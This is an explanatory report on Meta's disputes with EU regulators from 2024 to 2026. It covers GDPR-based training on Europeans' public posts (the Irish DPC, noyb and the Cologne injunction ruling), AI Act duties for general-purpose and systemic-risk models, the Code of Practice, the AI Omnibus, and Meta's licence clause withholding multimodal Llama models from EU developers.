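# Meta's disputes with the European Union over AI rules, 2024 to 2026

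## The two EU laws and what they ask of a company like Meta

Since 2024 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has had three disputes with European Union (EU) authorities over artificial intelligence. The first, over training Meta's AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The second, over new models that Meta has held back from the EU, involves both the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The third, over Meta's refusal to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the AI Act, falls under that Act alone.

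Both laws apply to Meta because it runs social networks and develops large AI models. Its networks hold many years of Europeans' posts, photos and comments, which are useful training material and also personal data. Its models include the Llama family and, more recently, the Muse family. For years it released Llama with open weights, publishing the trained parameters so that others could run and modify the models under Meta's licence. A model trained on the posts and then offered in Europe has to satisfy both laws, and complying with one does not guarantee compliance with the other.

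### The GDPR: a legal basis and a lead regulator

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person, including information in public posts. A company needs one of six legal bases for each use of such data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests.

The realistic legal bases for training AI on social media posts are consent and legitimate interests. If a company relies on consent, it may use only the posts of people who have agreed. Legitimate interests allow it to use posts without asking, provided that its interest is lawful, the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. People who don't want their posts used then have to object. The choice largely determines how much training data is available to a company with hundreds of millions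 of European users.

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. Meta's EU headquarters is in Dublin, so its lead regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (the Irish DPC). The other authorities can object to the Irish DPC's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit, settles disagreements with binding decisions. In urgent cases, another authority can impose measures in its own territory for up to three months. Fines for the most serious infringements can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

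### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it covers particular uses of AI. The *AI Act* overview from the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes a scale of risk levels, with bans on practices such as social scoring and strict rules for high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications. Meta's disputes concern Chapter V, which regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V, which it does through a department called the AI Office.

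The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its reading of the chapter. They do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under their rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic operations) and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text.

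The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply even if the model is free or the company is based outside the EU. Uploading a model for download counts as placing it on the market, and so does building it into a chatbot or phone app. Meta can therefore owe these duties for a model whose weights it never publishes. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution but another company builds the model into a product for the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the provider. This rule matters for the models that Meta has withheld from the EU.

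Every GPAI provider owes four things under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

- technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office on request
- information for companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems, so that they understand its capabilities and limits
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' refusals to allow text and data mining
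- a sufficiently detailed public summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The training summary is the part of the AI Act closest to the GDPR dispute. Providers must use it to tell the public what went into a model, but publishing it does not give them the legal basis that the GDPR requires for using personal data.

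The Act places the most capable models, whose effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread widely, in a category called "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs there if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for a GPAI model. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 55 adds four more duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

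A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan how much computing they will use in advance, the deadline can fall before training is complete. The provider may argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have already made a model safe, because it sees safeguards as a way of meeting the duties and holds that a model that needs them still belongs in the category.

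### The open-source exemption and where it stops

Meta releases open weights, so it would seem to qualify for one of the Act's exemptions. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to meet the two documentation duties or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about that data or how the developer handled copyright.

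| Duty | Ordinary GPAI model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
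| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses, or requires an extra licence for companies with more than a set number of users. Meta's Llama licences have included this last requirement. A licence may require users to credit the developer and may place proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

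The provider must not make money from access to the model either, and the Commission reads this broadly. It counts a model as monetised if the provider offers it only on its own platform and shows users paid advertisements there. It also counts a model as monetised if users must hand over personal data to get access, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing from it commercially.

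Lawmakers granted the exemption because open models support research and because publication already provides much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to secure. It does not cover models with systemic risk, because a developer can publish a model without testing it for dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents. Defenders of open release can fairly reply that it lets many more outsiders look for faults. But a developer cannot recall downloaded copies, which is a reason to assess the risks before release.

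Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that Meta released in July 2024, shows how the threshold works. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama Team put its pre-training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The figure is easy to check. A standard approximation allows six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

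6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold, and it excludes training done after pre-training, which the Commission also counts. The Act therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and releasing the weights openly does not exempt Meta from any of its obligations. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives roughly 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The exemption for that model would therefore depend on Meta's licence.

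The presumption for the larger model may not be permanent. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and that standard rises. In 2024 Meta's team described the 405B model as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4, which is far behind the leading models of 2026. Meta would have a reasonable argument that the model no longer belongs in the category, though that argument would not work for a new flagship model.

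### The Code of Practice

The Act's wording is general. For instance, it tells providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without specifying a method. The Code of Practice is meant to provide the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page of March 2025, the AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, including AI companies, rightsholders, academics and civil society groups. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright, while the other three dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governing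 it inside a company.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the final text appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance.

The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter offers practical steps towards the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. These two chapters are open to all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

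The safety chapter is the most demanding of the three. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, a company writes a framework for managing risk and applies it before major decisions such as a new release. The company identifies possible systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the company must add safeguards before going ahead. Four kinds of risk need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. A model riskier than those already on the EU market may need outside evaluators, and the company must file a first report on a serious incident within days.

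Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Center for AI Safety went further, writing that regulators would assume a company following the Code to be in compliance, but only harmonised European standards carry that legal presumption. The European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can count those commitments in a company's favour when it sets a fine. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, during the first year the AI Office would also treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

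A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. It has to show by other adequate means that it meets them, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company can sign only some of the chapters, but it then loses the benefits of the others. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Code describes itself as guidance that adds no obligations to those in the Act, a claim Meta disputes.

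### Dates, powers and the AI Omnibus

The GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the EU market from that date. Providers of models already on the market, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so updating an old Llama model does not bring the deadline forward. A model from a new pre-training run that is first offered in the EU in 2026 gets no grace period.

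For the first year, the Commission had no power to punish breaches of these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, including Meta. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding requested information or access to a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the AI Office prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with companies before using these powers.

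In the summer of 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June; it entered into force on 27 July. The law mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Rules for uses such as recruitment and education moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Press reports of a "delayed" AI Act generally refer to this law, which did not change the GPAI duties or their dates. It also gave systems already on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. A separate voluntary code, easily confused with the transparency chapter of the GPAI Code, covers that marking.

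The Omnibus increased the Commission's authority over companies like Meta in one respect. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms, a category that includes Facebook and Instagram. According to the same alert, the Commission had proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package of November 2025, but lawmakers split off the AI provisions to meet the August deadline, and the GDPR changes were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect.

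These disputes are separate from Meta's EU cases under other laws, including the competition case in which the Commission issued an order in June 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the order requires Meta to restore rival AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp for up to three years while the investigation continues.

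## Training on Europeans' posts: the halt of 2024 and the restart of 2025

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish DPC that it planned to train its large language model on the public posts of adults in the EU. The dispute that followed was mainly about whether the GDPR allows Meta to use the posts unless people object, or requires it to ask them first.

### The pause of June 2024

Meta began notifying its European users on 22 May 2024 and, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*, sent two billion notifications and emails with a link to an opt-out form. The new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June. Stefano Fratta, who worked on privacy policy at Meta, said the company would not use private messages to friends and family or content from European users under 18. He argued that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European data, and that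 models that learned nothing from Europe's culture and history would serve Europeans badly.

On 6 June noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group chaired by Max Schrems, asked 11 national data protection authorities to stop the plan immediately. noyb (2024) read the new policy much more broadly than Fratta did. In its view, Meta could feed years of posts, private images and online tracking data into an undefined "AI technology", and people seemed to have no way to get their data out. It wanted Meta to ask for consent.

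According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) also raised several issues with Meta, which then said in June 2024 that it would pause the training. The pause resulted from these talks, not from a formal ban. In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, so that authorities across the EU would judge AI training by the same criteria.

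The Board adopted its opinion on 17 December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for training AI on personal data and set out general criteria, but it did not rule on Meta's plan. Meta then revised the plan and submitted it again to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

### The plan of April 2025 and the regulators' response

Meta announced the new plan on 14 April 2025, with training to start on 27 May. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) listed two kinds of data: public content from adults, such as posts and comments, and people's interactions with Meta AI, the chatbot it had launched in Europe the month before. The public content also included profile pictures, activity in public groups, Marketplace reviews, and photos, videos and audio from public Instagram accounts. The plan excluded private posts. It set no cut-off date for old posts, and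 Meta's email to Facebook users said the company would use everything they had shared publicly since opening their accounts.

On 21 May the Irish Data Protection Commission listed the changes it had obtained:

- clearer notices to users, and a longer period in which to act on them
- a simpler objection form that works inside the apps and in every European country
- de-identification of the data, filtering of the training sets and filters on the model's output
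- updated risk assessments, including an assessment of Meta's legitimate interests

The Irish DPC also required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working. It neither prohibited the training nor declared it lawful. *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), took the statement to imply that the regulator had no objection. A week earlier, Schrems had said that, as far as noyb had heard, Meta's talks with the authorities had produced no "green light".

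Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened an urgent procedure against Meta under the GDPR and gave the company until 26 May to respond, according to press reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The procedure aimed to keep Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months.

On 14 May noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, and Meta replied that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). On 12 May the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an urgent injunction. The court heard the case (15 UKl 2/25) on 22 May and rejected the application the next day. In its written reasons, the court applied the legitimate-interests test to Meta's plan in detail.

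### Is Meta's interest lawful?

Under the first step of the test, a company needs a lawful interest that is clear, precise and real. noyb pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interests for targeted advertising. Schrems saw no reason to treat AI training better, since he thought Meta was putting profit above its users' rights in both cases. Meta said it wanted to offer Europeans AI that understands their languages, cultures and history.

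The Cologne court sided with Meta. Commercial interests can count as legitimate under the Court of Justice's case law, and Meta had described a specific product, an assistant adapted to regional habits that answers questions in chats, helps plan holidays and drafts texts. The Board's opinion and Hamburg's commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, both supported this view.

The Court of Justice's 2023 advertising judgment doesn't help noyb much at this step, because the court accepted that advertising could be a legitimate interest. The court then found that users' rights outweighed that interest, which makes the judgment more relevant to the third step.

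### Is it necessary to use the posts?

Using the data is necessary if it serves the interest and no equally suitable method intrudes less on people's privacy. noyb argued that Meta could ask for opt-in consent instead, because it has so many users that agreement from 10% of them would be enough for its AI to learn European languages. It added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models than Meta without access to social media data.

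In court, Verbraucherzentrale NRW argued that Meta could instead train on anonymised or synthetic data, or only on conversations with its chatbot, and that it should have to show that each item of data was necessary. Meta replied that it had no equally effective method that was less intrusive, particularly for learning regional usage.

The judges found no sufficiently reliable alternative to using the posts. They did not doubt that training a model takes large amounts of data, and they thought it more likely than not that Meta needed these particular posts for a regional model. In their view, a duty to justify every item would be impossible to meet and would rule out relying on legitimate interests for AI training, which the Board considers possible. They also reasoned that collecting text from the wider web would intrude more, because Meta's safeguards would not apply there. Hamburg's commissioner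 accepted in principle that using the posts was necessary, but questioned the use of details such as credit card numbers and vehicle number plates. The court considered that Meta's de-identification measures dealt with this concern.

Neither side's case on this step is fully convincing. noyb gave no evidence for its 10% figure, and although the success of other companies shows that good general models don't need Facebook posts, it doesn't show that those models know regional usage equally well. Meta had the burden of proof, but in urgent proceedings it only had to show that its account was slightly more likely than not, a lower standard than in a full trial.

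### Do people's rights outweigh the interest?

The third step, the hardest for Meta, depends mainly on whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data and how seriously it affects them.

noyb argued that every factor counted against Meta. By its account, Meta accepted objections only from people who opted out before training started. Meta would probably also be unable to honour other GDPR rights, such as the rights to see, correct and erase one's data, once the data was in a model. And since it published Llama for anyone to download, it could hardly recall a model afterwards. Meta's defence was that it used only public content, removed identifying details and let people object.

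The court partly agreed with the critics about users' expectations. It held that users could expect Meta to train AI only on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, the starting date in Meta's first announcement. Before then, many people knew little about how companies train AI, and Meta's terms included protections against outsiders scraping its networks. Hamburg's commissioner preferred a later date, 27 May 2025. He saw a fundamental difference between improving an existing service and developing a separate AI model that anyone can use.

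So for most of the posts, Meta could not rely on users' expectations. The court allowed their use because people could prevent it, either by objecting or by making their posts private. It found the objection form simple and the notice period of about six weeks long enough. It based these findings partly on a screenshot and a sworn statement from Meta. In July 2026 PPC Land reported on a study that found it took eight actions to object on Facebook or Instagram and criticised the lack of a single switch. People can still object, but the eight actions matter because the legality of using old posts depends so heavily on people's ability to do so.

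The court considered the effects on people limited. The posts were already public and search engines could find them, so training was unlikely to cause new social or professional harm. The judges acknowledged that a model can memorise and reproduce personal data, and that erasing data from a trained model is difficult. Meta told them it would leave such data out of later training, so that the information would gradually fade. This partly answers noyb's complaint about late objections, but it does not affect copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

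People who appear in someone else's posts have much less protection. Only the account holder can object or make the post private, and the accounts of schools, kindergartens and companies have no option to object. An adult's public photo of a child can therefore end up in the training data despite Meta's precautions. The court conceded that these people could not prevent the use of their data, but judged the intrusion fairly minor because of the de-identification and the size of the dataset. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the de-identification covered details such as full names, email addresses and bank accounts, but left faces in photos recognisable.

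The court also gave Meta's interest extra weight because the AI Act names global leadership in trustworthy AI as an EU goal. The Act played no other role in weighing the interests, and the judges stated that it does not displace the GDPR.

### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data that reveals such things as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice reads the ban strictly: if a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate out the sensitive items, a single one brings the whole set under the ban. The Cologne judges had no doubt that Meta's dataset would contain such items.

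One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The court applied it to what users post about themselves on public accounts, because they must know that anyone can read it. It could not apply the exception to what users post about other people, because a user who mentions a friend's illness, for example, cannot waive the friend's protection.

For those cases the judges drew on a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that the ban applies to a search engine operator only once a person asks it to remove a result. The Cologne court reasoned that Meta was not looking for sensitive information, and that the ban would likewise apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data. Otherwise, it argued, nobody in the EU could train generative AI on large datasets, which lawmakers who wanted Europe to lead in AI could not have intended.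 Those lawmakers knew about such training when they wrote the AI Act but created no special permission for it, and the court took this as a sign that they thought it already lawful.

This is the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine indexes pages that other people publish, while Meta hosts the posts and chooses to put them into a training set. The Court of Justice has twice held that the ban applies whether or not a company is looking for sensitive information. The Cologne judges answered that those cases concerned advertising and online medicine sales, which differ from AI training. But using an omission in the AI Act to narrow a GDPR ban is awkward, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact.

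The judges wrote that a court holding a full trial would have to consider referring the point to the Court of Justice. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", heise online reported. Valentino Halim, a commercial lawyer, welcomed the outcome but found parts of the reasoning surprising and left open whether the Court of Justice would support it.

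### Combining Facebook and Instagram data

The consumer organisation also relied on a third law, the Digital Markets Act. The Act forbids the largest online platforms to combine personal data from one of their main services with data from another unless the user consents. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into the same training set.

The court held that this was not "combining" in the legal sense. It read the rule as a safeguard against companies building user profiles by linking one person's data across services. Meta was adding partly de-identified fragments to an unstructured collection without matching them to individuals. Verbraucherzentrale NRW had support in some German legal commentary, which holds that pooling data to train AI is exactly the kind of advantage the law was meant to limit. The judges considered and rejected this view, but noted that they could not ask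 the European Commission or the Court of Justice in urgent proceedings.

### What the ruling left open

The German law firm Loschelder (2025) noted that the decision could not be appealed. This ended the request for an urgent injunction but did not settle the legal dispute. The judges had made only a summary assessment, on a lower standard of proof, and their decision does not bind courts or regulators elsewhere. It also did not cover conversations with Meta AI, because the consumer organisation had limited its application to public posts.

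Training began on 27 May 2025, according to Taylor Wessing. The German consumer group had sought an injunction to block it, but the court refused. Some later accounts get the ruling wrong. BABL AI's *noyb Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Over AI Training With User Data*, for instance, reports that the group won the injunction.

Hamburg dropped its urgent procedure after the Cologne ruling, according to conference slides by the German lawyer Flemming Moos (2025). Its commissioner had accepted much of Meta's case on the first two steps but still disagreed with the court about when users could have expected the training. Moos also recorded that a court in Schleswig refused a parallel injunction on 12 August 2025. That court found no urgency, so its refusal gives Meta little support on the substance.

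A class action is the larger financial risk. noyb said in May 2025 that it and similar groups would have years to bring one, and that paying €500 to each of Meta's roughly 400 million European users would cost about €200 billion. That estimate assumes that a court finds a breach and that every user is entitled to compensation, so it is more a negotiating figure than a forecast. noyb also argued that if Meta lost an injunction case, it would have to delete any model that contained unlawfully used EU data.

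GDPR changes still under negotiation in July 2026 could settle part of the dispute first by writing AI training into the law. The European Commission's draft confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, as long as people's rights do not outweigh those interests, and gave people an unconditional right to object. It also added a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. That exception would matter to Meta mainly if the Cologne court's reading of Article 9 did not hold.

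Meta has extended the opt-out approach to Muse, a personal AI agent that can work with a user's email and calendar, which it launched in the EU on 7 December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026), which cites the British edition of Meta's help pages, a setting that lets Meta use conversations to improve its models is on by default in the standard version. Users can switch it off under "Data controls", and Meta says this also keeps their earlier conversations out of future training. Meta excludes interactions containing private messages, including emails and Instagram direct messages. The switch is easier to use than the objection process for public posts, but users still have to find it, and noyb's argument for asking first applies at least as strongly to conversations with an agent that can read their email.

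## Models withheld from the EU, from Llama in 2024 to Muse in 2026

In July 2024, a month after pausing its training on Europeans' posts, Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, one that handles images, audio or video as well as text, everywhere except the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", Axios reported, and planned to withhold later multimodal models from the EU too. Meta wanted to build these models into many products, including its Ray-Ban smart glasses.

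The decision did not affect text-only models. Meta released the Llama 3.1 family, including the 405B model, in the EU that same month.

### The GDPR explanation and the British exception

Meta did not name a law in its statement. Axios attributed the decision to the question of how Meta could train models on European customers' data without breaching the GDPR. Meta said it had briefed regulators months before announcing its training plans and had received little feedback, but got dozens of questions after the pause. heise online's *Meta* left open whether the cause was the GDPR, the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act. The GDPR is the most plausible cause. The AI Act had not yet entered into force, its duties for general-purpose models were a year away, and nothing in it prohibits multimodal models.

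Meta planned to launch the model in the United Kingdom, even though the country kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. A Meta representative told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* concluded that Meta's complaint was about slow interpretation, not the GDPR itself. That position is coherent, because a company may well find one British regulator easier to deal with than a group of national authorities that can object to each other's decisions.

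But Meta was willing to launch in Britain even though the training question was unsettled there too. According to ITPro, Meta had also paused its British training plans and intended to work with the country's data regulator before starting.

The GDPR explanation also does not show why Meta withheld multimodal models but not text models. The training dispute covered written posts as well as photos, and Meta did not specify its concerns about images. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, the company built the first withheld models by adding a separately trained image component to Llama 3.1. EU developers already had Llama 3.1, so in effect Meta withheld only the image component. Photos of recognisable people may carry more legal risk than text, but Meta did not make that argument publicly.

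### How a licence withholds a downloadable model

On 25 September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2, which included two vision models, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, and two smaller text-only models. Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face, a popular site for downloading models, blocked EU access to the vision models but not to the text models. Developers can get around such a block once copies circulate elsewhere. The legal barrier is more lasting, because Meta claims rights in the weights and developers need its permission to use them.

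Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) excludes individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with "a principal place of business" there from its licence for multimodal models. Section 1(a) grants a "worldwide" licence to use, copy, modify and redistribute the models, but a later section incorporates Meta's Acceptable Use Policy. Near the end of that policy is the exclusion, under which the section 1(a) rights to multimodal models "are not being granted" to those individuals and companies. The restriction does not cover "end users of a product or service" that contains such a model.

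The clause applies to developers based in the EU, regardless of where people use the model. It does not cover Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, where the GDPR also applies, so a company in Oslo could use the vision models while a competitor in Copenhagen could not.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how the company interprets the restriction. Suppose that a Berlin start-up and a US company both want to use the 11B vision model in an app that describes photos to blind people:

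- The Berlin start-up may not download the model, adapt it or build the app on it. It can work with the text-only models, and it can use the US company's finished app like any other customer.
- The US company may build the app and sell it in the EU. Developers in its own Berlin office may work on the app, but a separate affiliate based in the EU may not.
- A consumer in Madrid may use the app but may not download the model for a private project. If she works for the US company, she may use the model in her job.

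These terms restrict less than the July announcement suggested. Axios had reported that the decision could also prevent companies outside the EU from offering products based on the models in Europe. Meta's final terms allowed those products, which put European developers at a disadvantage against American competitors in Europe.

Meta's terms expressly allow US companies to sell such products in the EU, so Meta would have difficulty arguing under the AI Act that it had clearly excluded the EU and so passed the provider's duties on to those companies.

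Meta kept the clause in later versions. In reply to *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, a question from the developer ptrdvn, Meta confirmed that the clause did not affect Llama 3.3, which is text only. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the clause word for word, although The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* called the limitation new. The clause had a greater impact on Llama 4 because the models released in April 2025 were all multimodal, leaving European developers without a text-only Llama 4 model.

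### Legal caution or pressure on regulators?

In September 2024, Meta signed an open letter to EU leaders along with Ericsson, Spotify and others. The signatories argued that Europe had become less competitive and less innovative than other regions and risked falling further behind in AI. They asked the EU to fix its "inconsistent regulatory decision making", particularly on open-source and multimodal models. Their most specific complaint, quoted in GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, was about the GDPR. They said interventions by data protection authorities had "created huge uncertainty" about what data companies could use to train AI.

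Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, found the letter vague. He pointed out that the signatories called EU regulation inconsistent without explaining how, and that none of the other big AI companies had signed. GZERO Media called the letter a pressure campaign with few specifics. But Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, identified an inconsistency. As he understood it, the GDPR is unclear about collecting data from the web, and authorities in countries such as France and the Netherlands had reached slightly different conclusions.

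Some critics saw the withholding as a tactic. The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now* argued that Meta and Apple, which had held back its own AI features, seemed to believe that denying Europe their technology would get them more favourable rules. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission, had called Apple's decision a "stunning, open declaration" that it was suppressing competition. Her remark is weak evidence about Meta because Apple's dispute concerned the Digital Markets Act.

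Meta's own conduct is better evidence for the critics' view. It announced that it would withhold future models when regulators could not yet have assessed them, and it published the open letter in the same month as Llama 3.2. The exclusion also did little to reduce its exposure under the GDPR. Refusing a licence to a Berlin start-up does not change what data went into a model, and people in the EU could still use that model through American products. Molnar-Kalo, a software architect, argued in *Request for Compliance with EU Regulations*, a plea for access, that vision models do not conflict with EU rules. OpenAI was already offering Europeans a model that accepts images.

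Some evidence also supports Meta's explanation. Regulators had questioned its training plans just before the announcement, and the European Data Protection Board did not issue its opinion on AI training until December. Meta also reacted similarly in Brazil. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, it withdrew generative AI models there after the national data protection authority struck down the part of its privacy policy that allowed training on users' data. In the EU, however, Meta acted before any ruling.

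The two explanations are compatible. The legal uncertainty was real, and Meta had an interest in showing European businesses and politicians its consequences. The uncertainty explains why Meta hesitated, but the form of the exclusion, which mainly affected European developers, is easier to explain as pressure.

### When Meta's products reached the EU

The delays have become much shorter since 2024, but Meta has not lifted the restriction on the older Llama models. It still explains that restriction on its developer site, alongside its newer Muse models.

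| Product | US launch | Position in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | Launched March 2025, text only | About 18 months |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | 25 September 2024 | No licence for EU developers | 26 months and continuing |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | No licence for EU developers | 20 months and continuing |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | On the market from 8 April 2026 | None |
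| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Licence open to EU developers | None |
| Muse agent | 8 September 2026 | Launched 7 December 2026 | 3 months |

When Meta paused training in June 2024, it said that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". It weakened that argument by launching the Meta AI assistant in the EU about two months before it began training on Europeans' posts. But the EU version was limited. TestingCatalog's *Meta limits AI features in EU over Llama 4 licensing* reported that it lacked image generation and multimodal features, and attributed this to Meta's decision to hold back Llama 4. Meta's glasses had the same problem. In 2024, heise online had predicted that without a multimodal model they would be "at most half-smart" in the EU.

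Meta changed its policy with Muse Spark. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Meta unveiled the multimodal model on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the AI Act requires, dates the model's placement on the EU market to "4/8/26", meaning 8 April, since Meta writes the month first. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by a Dublin research lab, also dates the model's publication to 8 April. Meta's summary does not show which of its apps offered the model to Europeans that day.

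The same document lists public Facebook and Instagram posts among the training data. Meta was therefore offering in the EU the kind of model it had withheld in 2024, trained on the kind of data that had caused the dispute. By then the Irish regulator had let the training go ahead and a German court had refused to stop it, which fits Meta's claim that it had been waiting for clarity. But the Board's December 2024 opinion had not been enough to change the terms for Llama 4 four months later.

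Meta also had more control over Muse Spark than over Llama. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted that Meta did not publish the weights and offered the model through its website and app, with a private preview for selected developers. Meta could therefore change or withdraw the model in Europe if a regulator objected.

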